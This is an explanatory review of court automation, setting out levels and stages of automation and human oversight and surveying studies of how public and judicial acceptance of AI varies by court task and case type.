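# Automation and human oversight in court AI: how public acceptance depends on the task

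## Court tasks, levels of automation and the human in the loop

Court automation is the use of software to do some or all of the work of handling and deciding legal cases. The software may be a calculator that follows fixed rules or an artificial intelligence (AI) system that has learned from past judgments. Its tasks range from sorting filings to issuing judgments. The judge may do nearly everything and use the software only to find documents, or the software may propose an outcome that the judge signs. With full automation, the software decides alone.

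People object to some uses of court automation more than others. Someone may be content to let software sort filings or set a parking fine, yet refuse to let it decide which parent a child will live with. The custody case usually has more documents and messier facts, and it is painful for everyone in it. The law gives the judge far more freedom, and a mistake does far more harm. The parent may also simply want to speak to a person. Because the cases differ in all these ways at once, comparing them does not show which difference explains the refusal. To find out, researchers have to vary one thing at a time, so they need fairly exact terms for how much the software does, what kind of case it handles and what "accepting" it means.

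### Levels and stages of automation

Engineers defined levels of automation long before courts had a use for them. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and introduced a ten-level scale. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 2 the computer offers a set of options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto. From level 7 to level 9 it acts first and tells the person less and less, and at level 10 it acts and ignores the person.

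A single level of automation is too coarse to describe most real systems. A court might let software find every relevant precedent unaided but leave the ruling wholly to the judge. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split the job into four decision stages, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and implementing it. In a court, these are roughly finding the law and the facts, working out what they imply, choosing among the possible rulings, and writing up and issuing the one chosen.

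Barysė and Sarel (2023), in *Algorithms in the court*, put the stages together with five levels (manual, low, intermediate, high and full) for a survey in Lithuania. Manual means no automation at any stage. The other four levels look like this, in slightly shortened wording:

| Decision stage | Low | Intermediate | High | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Software gathers and displays material and offers filters | Software also highlights what is relevant | Software gathers and filters material and displays it in order of priority | Software gathers, filters and prioritises, and displays nothing |
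| Analysing information | Software analyses and predicts; the human interprets | Software interprets too; the human watches for the unexpected | Software produces a result and displays it only in pre-set circumstances | Software produces a result and does not display it |
| Selecting a decision | Human and software both rank the options; the human's ranking counts first | Software ranks the options and displays all of them, with reasons | Software ranks the options and displays a shortlist, without reasons | Software makes the final ranking and does not display it |
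| Implementing the decision | Software acts once the human approves | Software acts unless the human vetoes in time | Software acts, informs the human only if the context requires it, and allows an override afterwards | Software acts and allows no human intervention |

The labels are easy to misread. "Low" automation already includes software that predicts case outcomes, so a person who prefers a low level is not asking for a judge who works without software. The stages also depend on one another. If software gathers the evidence but displays none of it, the judge has nothing to analyse, whatever level of automation the court has chosen for the analysis.

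Suppose a painter bills a shop owner 800 euros. The owner does not pay and replies only with an email complaining that one wall is unfinished, so the painter sues.

When the level of automation is low throughout, the software collects the claim form, the invoice and the emails, and the judge can filter them by date or sender. The software adds up the interest due and predicts that claims of this type usually succeed, but the judge works out what the email about the wall means. The judge and the software each rank the possible rulings (the full 800 euros, a reduced sum, nothing), and the judge's ranking prevails if they disagree. The judge approves the order, and the software sends it.

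At an intermediate level, the software highlights the email for the judge and also interprets it, for example as a complaint about a tenth of the work. The judge monitors that interpretation for anything odd. The software then ranks the rulings, with 720 euros at the top, and displays the full ranking with its reasons. The order goes out unless the judge objects within, say, two days.

Full automation leaves the judge with no task. The software assembles a file that nobody sees, reaches a view on the wall, sets a sum and issues the order. The shop owner might still have a right of appeal to a human judge, but the levels cover only the steps up to the first decision. This is a gap, because an automatic order with an easy appeal is very different from one without.

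### In, on and out of the loop

A shorter set of terms places the human in, on or out of the "loop". Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish the first two by what happens when the person does nothing. If no decision is made, the person is in the loop and works as a gate. If the decision goes ahead by default but the person could have stopped or changed it, the person is on the loop and works as a switch. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes a person as out of the loop when the system runs without direct human input or intervention.

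datos.gob.es (2026), a Spanish government site on open data, offers everyday cases. A bank's software blocks suspicious payments and an analyst can reverse the block, which puts the analyst on the loop. A building's climate control adjusts the temperature from its sensors with everyone out of the loop. The site adds a further role, the human in command, who sets the rules and limits under which the software works, as when a company decides which customer emails an AI may answer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) has a similar category, "over the loop", for people who set objectives and review overall performance. A court president who lets software handle undefended claims under 1,000 euros, and reads a monthly report on the results, would hold such a role without ever touching the painter's case.

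On the ten-level scale, a system at level 5 acts only if a human approves, while at level 6 it acts unless a human vetoes. Baum and Laux criticise the scale for treating this change as just another small step. In the bottom row of the table for courts, the change falls between the low and intermediate levels. If the judge is ill for a week, an order at the low level waits until the judge returns, but at the intermediate level it goes out without anyone having looked at it.

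A gate guarantees that a person acted, but not that they thought about the decision. On Baum and Laux's definition, a judge who signs every proposed order unread is still in the loop, because no order issues without the signature. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, sets a stricter test for "meaningful" oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It reserves the word for active involvement that improves the decisions, and treats a process as in effect automated when the reviewer accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. Review that exists on paper but rarely changes the result is usually called nominal review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* rates in-the-loop control as the strongest and slowest kind, and the one that turns into rubber-stamping as the number of cases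 grows. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) want the phrase "human in the loop" used much less, because it suggests safety without specifying what the human does.

Many courts that use AI for decisions will want a hybrid procedure, in which a human judge consults a machine recommendation and keeps the final say. Baum and Laux's example is a judge who receives a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending and weighs it alongside legal reasoning and personal impressions of the case. They count the judge's thinking as separate from the machine's because the judge could in principle have reached the same view independently. That is clearly true of a judge who has read the file, but less clearly true of one who has read only the software's summary of it. This is one reason why automating the first stage, which looks harmless, can weaken the human part of all the later stages.

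### Complexity, discretion and stakes

The common view that complex cases need a human is ambiguous, because a case can be technically or emotionally complex. Technical complexity comes from many rules, figures or documents, while emotional complexity comes from relationships, distress or personal circumstances. Yalcin, Themeli and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms*, separated the two by writing three versions of one divorce. In the plain version, the couple share costs and property equally. The technical version adds unequal shares, a mortgage and an inheritance. The emotional version adds details such as the partner's mental health problems.

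Discretion, the freedom the law leaves the judge to choose among several permitted outcomes, is distinct from difficulty. A tax dispute over ten years of accounts can be exhausting and still have one lawful answer, while a judge with a two-page file on a first-time shoplifter may be free to choose anything from a warning to a custodial sentence. Discretion also doesn't depend on how emotional a case is. A marriage may end terribly and still leave the court little to decide. Dory Reiling, a retired judge, writes in *Courts and Artificial Intelligence* that in a regular Dutch divorce the court checks whether the couple's own arrangement complies with the law, and that the judgment is a largely automatic document confirming that it does.

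Reiling's own account of civil and administrative cases is based on how complex the information is and how predictable the outcome is. Predictability is close to the absence of discretion, but a case can have one without the other. If judges have wide discretion and nearly all use it in the same way, software can forecast the ruling accurately even though the law doesn't dictate it. People who think machines should handle predictable cases would let software decide such a case, but people who think machines should stay away from discretion would not.

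All of this is separate from the stakes, meaning what the parties could lose. Reiling reports that courts in the United Kingdom used a simple electronic form to work out what divorcing spouses could afford in maintenance. A small error in the form added a person's debts to their assets instead of subtracting them. Nobody noticed the error, which produced wrong figures in 3,638 cases over two periods between 2011 and 2015. The task was arithmetic, about as low in technical complexity as court work gets, but people's incomes depended on it. A rule that based human review on complexity would have exempted this form. The EDPS (2026) checklist for human intervention instead bases oversight on risk, with heavier procedures where the processing is likely to endanger people's rights and lighter ones elsewhere.

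The parking fine and the custody case are at opposite extremes on nearly all of these measures, so comparing them illustrates the contrast vividly but is a poor test of which measures affect public acceptance.

### Acceptance, fairness and legitimacy

Acceptance means willingness to have a tool used in a court case. Studies measure it in different ways, which do not always agree. Yalcin and colleagues had participants rate a judge's fairness, lack of bias, trustworthiness and predictability on nine-point scales, and combined the ratings into a trust score. They separately asked how likely participants would be, on a scale of 1 to 11, to submit the case to the local court. The painter with the unpaid invoice might trust a machine judge less than a human one but still file the claim, because the machine is quick and cheap.

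Perceived fairness is how fair people judge a procedure to be, whatever its actual accuracy or legality. How it is measured depends on the wording of the question. Barysė and Sarel asked which level of automation "would best ensure the fairest verdict in most cases", which concerns results, and they note that they did not ask directly about procedural fairness. A respondent could believe that software gets more verdicts right and still feel that trial by software is an unfair way to treat a person.

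A court has normative legitimacy if it has the right to decide cases, and perceived legitimacy if people believe it has that right and should be obeyed. A tribunal that convicts whomever the crowd hates may be widely seen as legitimate without having any right to decide. Similarly, a survey in which 80 percent of people approve of a machine judge would not show that the machine has the right to judge. A sound philosophical argument that it has this right would not, by itself, make people obey its rulings.

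Much of the reason to study perceptions comes from research on procedural justice, above all by the psychologist Tom Tyler. Tyler argued that people judge police and courts largely by how they were treated, and not only by whether they won. They care about having a chance to speak, neutrality, respect, and whether the official seemed to be trying to do right by them. People who feel fairly treated are more inclined to see the authority as legitimate, which in turn makes them more inclined to obey it even when they lose and nobody is watching. Yalcin and colleagues cite this research for a strong connection between treatment and trust in judges, and Barysė and Sarel point to the cooperation of litigants. Courts depend on that cooperation because they cannot force every litigant to comply.

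It is hard to guess how well a machine judge would meet Tyler's criteria. Software can apply the same rule to everyone, which should help with neutrality, but a party who types a statement into a form may not feel heard. Tyler's evidence concerns human officials, and its extension to software is a hypothesis that needs testing.

### How to read a vignette experiment

Much of that testing uses vignette experiments, in which researchers write several versions of a short story, give each participant one at random, and compare the ratings. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a clear difference in ratings must come from the difference in the text. In their first experiment, Yalcin and colleagues recruited 608 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. All of them imagined an agreed divorce. The researchers divided them into six groups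 by type of judge (an experienced human or a fully automated AI that applied legislation and case law) and type of case (simple, technical or emotional).

Such a design can show whether people trust the machine less overall and whether there is an interaction effect, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on another. Suppose the human judge scores 7 and the machine 6 in the simple case, a gap of 1 point. In the emotional case the human still scores 7 but the machine drops to 5, so the gap is 2. The extra point is the interaction effect, because using a machine judge lowers trust more in the emotional case than in the simple one. Researchers need the human's ratings to interpret the machine's drop to 5. If the human had also dropped, to 6, the gap would have stayed at 1, and the right conclusion would be that an upsetting divorce lowers trust in any judge.

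Yalcin and colleagues compared a human judge with a fully automated one, so we cannot infer from their ratings how people would feel about a hybrid procedure. The couple in their scenario had already agreed to separate, and the added details were meant to leave the outcome unchanged, so the experiment tests the effect of complexity but hardly addresses discretion. They published the study in April 2022, some months before the release of ChatGPT, and their participants probably pictured a different kind of artificial intelligence from the kind people use now.

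## Acceptance by stage of the court's work

A court can automate one step of a case and leave the rest to the judge, so people may accept software at some steps and not at others. The most direct evidence comes from the Lithuanian survey for which Barysė and Sarel built their grid of stages and levels. It surveyed 269 people (the paper's introduction misprints the number as 296) in May and June 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. Lithuanian courts already had an online portal and recorded their hearings, but judges did not use AI. Respondents read about a "program" that searches, analyses and drafts, but were not told how it works.

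The researchers invited people through a legal news site, Facebook groups, personal contacts and a university for older people. Of the respondents, 53 worked in law, and about half had been to court in some role, most often as a witness and only two as judges. This is a convenience sample, so the percentages describe these respondents and not Lithuanians in general.

### Searching, and everything after it

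Each respondent saw the four stages on separate pages and chose, for each, the level of automation most likely to produce a fair verdict. They answered as follows:

| Level chosen | Acquiring information | Analysing information | Selecting a decision | Implementing the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 10% | 14% | 16% | 18% |
| Low | 20% | 49% | 49% | 46% |
| Intermediate | 39% | 19% | 21% | 17% |
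| High | 27% | 16% | 13% | 17% |
| Full | 2% | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Stage is irrelevant | 2% | 1% | 0% | 1% |

For acquiring information, 68 percent chose an intermediate level of automation or higher, compared with about 36 percent for each of the later stages. At every stage, almost nobody wanted full automation, and only a small minority wanted no software at all.

Acceptance drops once, after the search for information, and then stays level, so the last three of the four columns are nearly the same. In Barysė and Sarel's tests, the first stage differed from each of the others, but the others did not differ detectably among themselves. People therefore did not become steadily more protective of the judge's role as a case moved towards its verdict.

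To measure the drop, they numbered the levels from 1 (manual) to 5 (full) and ran a regression, which estimates how far the average answer shifts from one stage to another. Acquiring information is the baseline:

Preferred level = 2.91 − 0.50 (if analysing) − 0.56 (if selecting) − 0.52 (if implementing)

On average, respondents therefore wanted an almost exactly intermediate level (3) for the search and a level between low and intermediate (about 2.4) for everything else. Each person gave up to four answers, which tend to be similar, so the researchers clustered the standard errors by respondent to avoid treating the 1,067 answers as if they came from 1,067 people. The drop hardly changes when they control for age, gender, profession and attitudes to technology.

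However, the stage explains only about 5 percent of the variation in the answers. Adding people's knowledge of legal technology, their trust in it and similar attitudes raises this to 26 percent. Respondents who scored one point higher on the seven-point trust scale preferred a level about 0.19 higher, whatever the stage. Barysė (2022), in *People's Attitudes towards Technologies in Courts*, likewise found that support for court technology depends mainly on how useful people expect it to be, but also heavily on trust.

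Barysė and Sarel offer several explanations for the drop, none of which they tested. People use search engines every day and may expect a court's search tool to work just as well. They may also fear that a judge who has already formed an opinion will look only for material that supports it. Or they may doubt that current algorithms can do the later work of analysing, selecting and implementing, for instance because they expect bias.

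The wording of the options suggests a further explanation. At the search stage, "intermediate" meant that the program highlights the most relevant material but the judge must select it. At the analysis stage, it meant that the program analyses and interprets, and the judge adjusts the result only if necessary. At the last stage, it meant that the program writes the judgment and the judge has a limited time to reject it. Under the "intermediate" option, then, the judge makes the choice at the search stage but only checks the program's work at the other two. A respondent who wanted the program to propose and the judge to choose at every stage would have picked "intermediate" for the search and "low" for the rest.

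The drop disappears when the answers are grouped by who makes the choice. About 29 percent would let the program take the lead in the search (high or full automation), compared with about 36 percent at each later stage (intermediate, high or full). This grouping is rough because the options do not match perfectly. Even so, it makes the survey weaker evidence of special trust in automated searching than it first appears, and better evidence that most respondents wanted the judge to make the choices at every stage.

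### Lawyers and the written judgment

Lawyers answered much like everyone else, except about the final stage. Non-lawyers preferred a level 0.47 lower for implementing the decision than for the search. For lawyers the drop was about 0.76, or 0.29 larger. This interaction effect is fragile. It is based on 53 people and is significant at the usual 5 percent threshold, but not at the far stricter one mentioned in the article's text. The median lawyer and the median non-lawyer also chose the same level.

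The question about "implementation" concerned who prepares the document containing the final decision and its reasoning, so the lawyers' doubts are less odd than the clerical-sounding name makes them seem. Lawyers explain that reasoning to clients and attack it on appeal. Barysė and Sarel suggest that the doubts may reflect conservatism or experience of arguing before human judges. They also suggest financial self-interest, since lawyers earn money by trying to influence what the judge writes.

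Separate evidence suggests that lawyers rate a text lower merely because they believe AI wrote it. Harašta and colleagues tested this with 75 Czech lawyers and law students, according to *Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026), an evidence review for the Nuffield Foundation, a British charitable trust. Each participant scored two legal documents, one labelled as human work and the other as AI work. People had written both, and the researchers swapped the labels between two groups. Documents labelled as human averaged 4.69 out of 5 for correctness, against 4.21 for those labelled as AI. Yet 93 percent of participants expected full automation of legal drafting to become possible.

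Many lawyers use the tools despite distrusting them. In a survey of more than 700 British legal professionals by LexisNexis, a company that sells legal software, 61 percent of lawyers said in 2025 that they used AI for work, while 77 percent worried about inaccurate or invented information. LexisNexis did not publish its methods. Chien and Kim's trial with 91 American legal aid workers, which Sargeant also reviews, found a similar pattern. After the trial, 75 percent intended to keep using generative AI, although more than 70 percent were at least as concerned about it as before.

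Usage figures cannot stand in for public acceptance. A usage rate describes what lawyers do, often to save time, while trust describes what the public feels and an error rate describes how the software performs. A table that sets these figures side by side for different legal tasks therefore does not show a gradient from tasks that people happily automate to tasks that they refuse to. Suppose 60 percent of lawyers use AI for research and 30 percent of the public would trust it to sentence someone. Perhaps only 30 percent of the public would trust it with research too, so the 30-point difference does not show that acceptance depends on the task. To establish a gradient, researchers must ask the same people, or randomly assigned groups, the same question about every task.

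### Fines, bail and prison

In an online survey published in 2024, 150 Americans each read about judges using AI tools in bail decisions, in sentencing and in writing a legal decision, then rated on a seven-point scale how much they would trust AI with each task. They trusted it more to set fines and fees than to decide who was eligible for bail. They trusted it less to set the length of a sentence than to do any other task, including drafting the judge's decision.

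These ratings do not follow the order of the stages. Drafting comes later in the case than sentencing but scored higher. Setting a fee and setting a prison term both involve selecting a decision, yet people rated them differently. They may mind a threat to someone's liberty more than to their money, or they may see a fee as a calculation and a prison term as a judgment about a person. The survey cannot separate these explanations because its money tasks were both lower in stakes and more like arithmetic. The participants were also a convenience sample of people used to computers, and they answered only one question per task.

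According to Sargeant's summary, a much larger American study by Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025) surveyed 1,800 people about a judge who used no AI, one who used it as a supplement, and one who relied on it entirely. People viewed the judge without AI most favourably. Ratings fell most sharply when the judge relied on AI entirely, especially for perceived legitimacy and procedural justice. Complete reliance is near the top of the scale in the Lithuanian grid, a level that hardly any Lithuanian respondents wanted.

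Black participants gave somewhat higher ratings overall for legitimacy and procedural justice than White and Hispanic participants. People who thought that judges trust AI tended to trust it more themselves, and this link was stronger among Black participants. The researchers suggest that some groups may see AI as a possible corrective to human bias. That would make sense for people who expect a human judge to treat them worse, but the evidence is indirect. Higher ratings across all versions of the judge don't show a preference for the version with AI. The link between the two kinds of trust is only a correlation, and people who like AI may simply assume that judges like it too.

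### What judges would hand over

*Interacting with AI at Work* (Solovey, Flanagan and Chen, 2025) reports on three one-hour focus groups with 12 serving UK judges: five from the Supreme Court, one from the Court of Appeal, five from the High Court and one from the county court. The discussions reveal the judges' reasons, which a tick-box survey would miss, but cannot show how common any view is among judges. The sample also over-represents the top courts, whose judges have more time for each case and rarely hear disputed witness evidence.

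The judges were happy to hand many tasks to AI, including proofreading, producing versions of a judgment for the public or for a child, and making routine orders such as extensions of time, where, as one put it, "if it goes wrong, it's reversible". They saw promise in software that finds the relevant pages in document collections too large for anyone to read. They also thought AI could support sentencing by analysing the background and precedents and recommending a sentence, and could help decide a fair sum in a personal injury settlement. These last two uses are part of selecting the decision, though AI would only advise.

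The judges wanted to keep evaluation for themselves. One described the job as noticing when logic leads to a plainly wrong result and finding a practical and humane answer instead. Supreme Court judges also insisted on writing their own judgments. A judicial assistant might prepare a chronology for them, but they would still consult the original documents when writing.

The judges' views on using AI to set out the facts show why a stage is too broad a category. On appeal, the trial court has already settled the facts, and one judge called setting them out again "extremely tedious". Judges would gladly let AI do it. At trial, the facts may depend on which witness is telling the truth, and the judges would not rely on AI to set them out. The county court judge called finding the facts the main part of the job and was firm that a human should do it. Both tasks would count as acquiring and analysing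 information on the Lithuanian grid.

A task can also suit AI in principle but be too hard for the available tools. Several judges had tested chatbots on cases they knew well. One got invented citations and a summary that reversed the ruling, in language evidently taken from the case. Another found Microsoft's Copilot very bad at summarising a group of documents. Better tools might overcome that objection, but a second worry would remain. A judge who browses the papers comes across things that nobody thought to look for, and junior judges who rely on summaries may never learn to do so.

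Some judges made an exception for small money claims, which they could imagine AI resolving from start to finish. One contrasted a "cheap and cheerful" tool for a £500 dispute over a second-hand car with decisions to send someone to prison or take their children into care. Another pointed out that people issue about 1.5 million of these claims a year and the vast majority never get to a judge. For those claims, the alternative to an automated decision may be no decision at all. One participant went further and thought human involvement harmful in most sentencing for minor offences, because it lets each judge's preferences affect the result. Solovey and colleagues do not attribute quotations to individuals, so it is unclear how many judges shared these views. The groups also included at most one judge from the county court, which handles small claims.

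Larger surveys in other countries find a similar preference for assistance over replacement. In Martinho's representative survey of Portuguese judges (2024), cited by Solovey and colleagues, the judges were wary of robot judges but enthusiastic about AI clerks. Sargeant reports a study by Fine, Le and Miller (2023) of 131 American judges, who wanted risk assessment tools to remain advisory. About 64 percent did not believe AI held promise for removing bias.

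In the only study in Sargeant's review that put the same questions to judges and the public, Ludwig and colleagues (2024) asked 267 judges at Bavarian regional courts and 298 members of the German public about algorithms that inform sentencing. The judges were far more sceptical. Information about unequal sentencing made the public more accepting but did not change the views of the judges, who already knew about the problem. Public acceptance of a machine thus depends partly on what people believe about human judges, and a court that publishes evidence of its own inconsistency may increase public demand for software that its judges do not want.

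Judges also disagree about whether writing the reasons is part of deciding. In Shenzhen, China, where courts routinely use a large language model in civil cases, Liu and Li (2024) found that the judge decides first, the model drafts the reasons, and the judge revises them. One of the British judges wanted similar help with about three-quarters of each judgment (the facts, the law and the parties' arguments) but would still write the decision personally. Liu and Li warn that a model asked to justify a conclusion may select whatever supports it. A judge who has to write the reasons may discover that they do not support the decision, and the Shenzhen arrangement weakens that check.

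### The tribunal experiments

Summarising documents is one of the uses of AI that judges have adopted most readily. In September 2025 a tax tribunal judge became the first in England and Wales to confirm in a reported decision that AI had summarised the parties' documents. The judge left none of the evaluation to AI. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* describes training materials that encourage immigration judges to use AI to summarise evidence bundles, the files of documents that the parties submit. If the public worried only about AI in the later stages of a case, it should have little objection to these summaries.

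Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) found that the British public minds AI assistance in tribunals a great deal. Sargeant explains that the researchers ran two vignette experiments with members of the public, using quotas to make the samples representative of the UK. The vignettes concerned the Social Entitlement Chamber, the tribunal that hears appeals over welfare benefits. Some participants read about the existing process and others about the same process with AI assistance. News coverage has made the result sound even more dramatic than it is. Legal Futures' *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"* compares answers "in hearings with no AI" with answers when AI summarised the bundle, which wrongly suggests that the participants had been in real hearings.

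In the first experiment, with 1,186 people, the AI summarised the bundle. Among those who read about the existing process, 33.3 percent strongly agreed that it allowed the judge to make an informed decision, compared with 7.5 percent of those who read about the process with the AI summary. The share who agreed that the process ensured fairness fell from 57.9 to 21.7 percent. In the second experiment, with 1,242 people, the AI recorded and summarised the hearing. Agreement that the judge could make an informed decision fell from 30.4 to 19.0 percent, and agreement that the process was fair fell from 23.3 to 14.5 percent. Ratings of dignity, privacy and transparency also fell in both experiments.

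These are large effects for tools that leave the decision to the judge. They do not show how a benefits claimant would react after a real appeal, which the tool might have made quicker. Sargeant found no study of people whose own cases had gone through an AI-assisted process in the UK justice system. But the participants' comments suggest that they understood what the tool was for and disliked it. Many saw it as a shortcut that a judge should not take, or as a threat to the claimant's voice and dignity, and some suspected that the government might use it to manipulate results.

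The finding fits the idea that people want the judge to choose which information matters. It is hard to reconcile with the idea that they are comfortable with automation in the early stages. A search tool that highlights a doctor's letter leaves the judge to read it and decide what it is worth. A tool that summarises the letter in half a sentence, or omits it, takes part of that decision away from the judge. Summarising involves both acquiring and analysing information, and a judge who reads only the summary cannot tell what is missing.

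Other differences could account for the gap between the British and Lithuanian results. Barysė and Sarel asked participants which arrangement would give the fairest verdict, and offered several that used software. Tomlinson and colleagues asked for ratings of one process, including how it treated people. The British participants also answered after generative AI had become widely known for making mistakes, and they were judging a dispute between a citizen and the state.

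Participants may have objected to a judge not reading the file, whoever wrote the summary, rather than to the use of a machine. In an experiment in Kenya, also in Sargeant's review, Flanagan and colleagues (2025) varied only the kind of help the judge had. In a nationally representative sample of 2,246 people, some read about a judge whose decision drew on legal analysis by a human law clerk, and others about a judge with an AI clerk. The two decisions did not differ significantly in perceived legitimacy, and people rated the AI version above the midpoint of the scale.

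Kenya differs from Britain in many ways, including how much people already trust the courts, and legal analysis is a different task from summarising evidence. Research on note-taking in English social care also suggests that British people do not object to all AI summaries. Meers, Leishman and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,127 carers on tools that record and summarise assessment meetings. According to Sargeant, participants trusted the notes about as much as manual ones if a human reviewed them, and less if nobody did. But a social worker who reviews the notes was at the meeting and can remember what the software left out, whereas a tribunal judge who has not read the bundle has nothing to compare the summary with. A new version of the tribunal experiment could add one group in which a human clerk writes the summary and another in which the judge reads both the full bundle and the AI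 summary. This could show whether people object to the use of AI or to the judge not reading the full bundle.

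## Simple, technically complex and emotionally complex cases

Some of the British judges who wanted to keep evaluation for themselves could still imagine AI resolving a small money claim from start to finish. Yalcin and colleagues likewise expect algorithmic judges to start with small and uncontested claims. Both views fit the common assumption that people will accept more automation in simpler cases.

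The assumption can mean either that people trust a machine judge less as a case becomes more complex, or that their trust in it falls further below their trust in a human judge.

### One divorce in three versions

Yalcin and colleagues used three versions of an agreed divorce: a plain one, a technical one with a mortgage and an inheritance, and an emotional one with a partner's mental health problems. After the first experiment with 608 Americans, they publicly registered their predictions and repeated the experiment with 1,214 more.

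They also checked that the added details worked as intended. In both experiments, participants found the technical and emotional versions more complicated than the plain one, and about as complicated as each other. So if those two versions affect trust differently, it is probably not because one seemed more complicated.

In the first experiment, the human judge averaged 6.64 on the nine-point trust scale and the algorithm 5.71. Participants trusted the algorithm less in the emotional version than in the plain one, while the technical details made no detectable difference. The second experiment produced the same pattern for the algorithm, with overall averages of 6.58 for the human judge and 5.65 for the algorithm. Unlike in the first experiment, participants also trusted the human judge less in both the technical and emotional versions than in the plain one.

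In the second experiment, emotional complexity lowered trust in both judges and left the gap between them roughly unchanged. Technical complexity lowered trust only in the human judge, which narrowed the gap. Contrary to the common assumption, trust in the algorithmic judge came closest to trust in the human judge in the technically complex case, a divorce involving a mortgage and an inheritance. Yalcin and colleagues suggest that people may be relatively more open to algorithmic judges when a case is technically complex.

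Willingness to go to court followed a different pattern, with the algorithm reducing it about as much in a plain divorce as in a complicated one. Neither experiment found an interaction between the type of judge and the type of case. On the 11-point scale, participants averaged 8.39 with the human judge and 5.61 with the algorithm in the first experiment, and 8.30 and 5.36 in the second. They were also less willing to submit a complicated divorce than a plain one, whoever the judge was. In the first experiment, willingness fell from 7.58 in the plain version to 6.77 in the technical one and 6.67 in the emotional one.

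Yalcin and colleagues think the type of judge affected willingness so strongly that complexity had no further effect. It is also possible that they missed a small interaction. Answers about the algorithm varied widely, with a standard deviation of more than three points, which makes small differences hard to detect.

Participants expected the machine to be faster and cheaper than the human judge. In the second experiment, they expected complications to slow down the human but not the machine. The machine's expected speed advantage was therefore greatest in complicated cases, but it did not make participants noticeably more willing to file them.

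### The size of the effects

It is hard to tell whether a gap of 0.93 points in trust is large without knowing how much individual ratings vary. Cohen's d, a standard measure of effect size, therefore divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of the ratings. In the second experiment the standard deviation was 1.60 for the human judge and 1.91 for the algorithm, which combine to about 1.76:

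d = (6.58 − 5.65) / 1.76 = 0.53

If the ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.53 means that a randomly chosen participant who read about the human judge would give a higher rating than one who read about the algorithm about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no difference between the judges. For willingness to go to court, the gap was 2.94 points and the standard deviation about 2.83, so d is 1.04 and the figure rises to about 77 percent.

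To compare the type of judge with the type of case, Yalcin and colleagues used partial eta squared. It takes the variation in ratings that one factor accounts for and divides it by the sum of that variation and the variation that nothing in the experiment accounts for. For trust, the values were as follows, with the pooled column adding a third study for a total of 3,039 people:

| Effect on trust | First experiment | Second experiment | Pooled |
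|---|---|---|---|
| Human or algorithmic judge | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Type of case | not significant | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Interaction of judge and case | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.003 |

In the second experiment, the type of judge accounted for more than ten times as much variation in trust as the interaction between the type of judge and the type of case. In the pooled data, it accounted for more than twenty times as much. The interaction was statistically significant each time, so it is probably real, but it is tiny.

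This comparison depends on how strongly the researchers varied each factor. They replaced an experienced judge with a fully automated system, which is about the largest change they could have made to the judge, but they varied the case much less, by adding a few sentences about a mortgage or an illness to a friendly divorce. Even on the question of how complicated the divorce was, the three versions produced a partial eta squared of only 0.08 to 0.09. A bitter custody fight might have produced a larger interaction.

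All three versions were also simple in the legal sense. Yalcin and colleagues explain that lawyers call a civil case simple when the parties have settled the outcome and the judge only has to sign, after briefly checking that it meets minimum legal standards. The couple with the mortgage had settled too. The experiments therefore compare an easy agreement with two harder ones, and cannot show how people would feel about a machine deciding who is right. The researchers add that a legally simple case may still be hard to automate, because even a routine case can involve a good deal of human difficulty.

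### Forty-six disputes in Japan

Asking about a wider range of disputes gives a better idea of which ones people would hand to AI. *Psychological features of dispute content and public acceptance of AI* (Fujita and Watamura, 2026) surveyed 1,384 Japanese adults about 46 disputes, each described in one sentence. An ethics committee approved the survey in August 2023, so respondents answered it after ChatGPT's release. They rated each dispute 1 (definitely AI), 2 (relatively AI), 3 (relatively human) or 4 (definitely human), with no neutral option. An average above 2.5 indicates a preference for a human.

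The averages ran from 2.46 for a traffic accident to 3.06 for a divorce. Only the accident and an online scam, at 2.48, fell on the AI side. For the other 44 disputes people leaned towards a human, sometimes barely. The table shows a selection, together with the averages from a later experiment that used a five-point scale:

| Dispute | Survey (midpoint 2.5) | Experiment (midpoint 3) |
|---|---|---|
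| Traffic accident at a red light | 2.46 | 2.43 |
| Online scam | 2.48 | 2.32 |
| Misuse of another company's patent or trademark | 2.52 | 2.33 |
| Online purchase that never arrived | 2.54 | 2.31 |
| Large-scale drug trafficking | 2.71 | 2.23 |
| Poor-quality goods bought in person | 2.77 | 2.70 |
| Child custody | 3.00 | 3.24 |
| Murder | 3.02 | 2.81 |
| Divorce | 3.06 | 3.23 |

Fujita and Watamura then ran a factor analysis, which groups items that the same people tend to answer in similar ways. It produced two groups, which they call institutional and interpersonal. The institutional group includes patents, data leaks, false advertising and broken contracts, and the interpersonal group includes divorce, custody, violence against a child and fights. Respondents leaned towards a human more strongly in interpersonal disputes (an average of 2.89) than in institutional ones (2.65).

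The two groups overlap heavily. The first factor accounts for 57.3 percent of the variation in the answers and the second for only another 4.2 percent. The two factors have a correlation of about 0.8, so someone who wants a human to decide a divorce will usually want one for a patent case too. When the researchers repeated the analysis on the later experiment, ten of the 46 disputes changed groups, including armed robbery and the bribery of an official. Disputes about families, fights and stalking stayed in one group, and those about patents, scams and data leaks stayed in the other.

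Like the American experiments, these ratings suggest that people do not mind a machine handling technically difficult cases. Patent and pollution cases can require a lot of expert evidence, yet they scored 2.52 and 2.61, while a fight in which someone got hurt scored 3.01. However, Fujita and Watamura did not ask how complex each dispute seemed, and a respondent reading one sentence about a patent may not have thought of that evidence.

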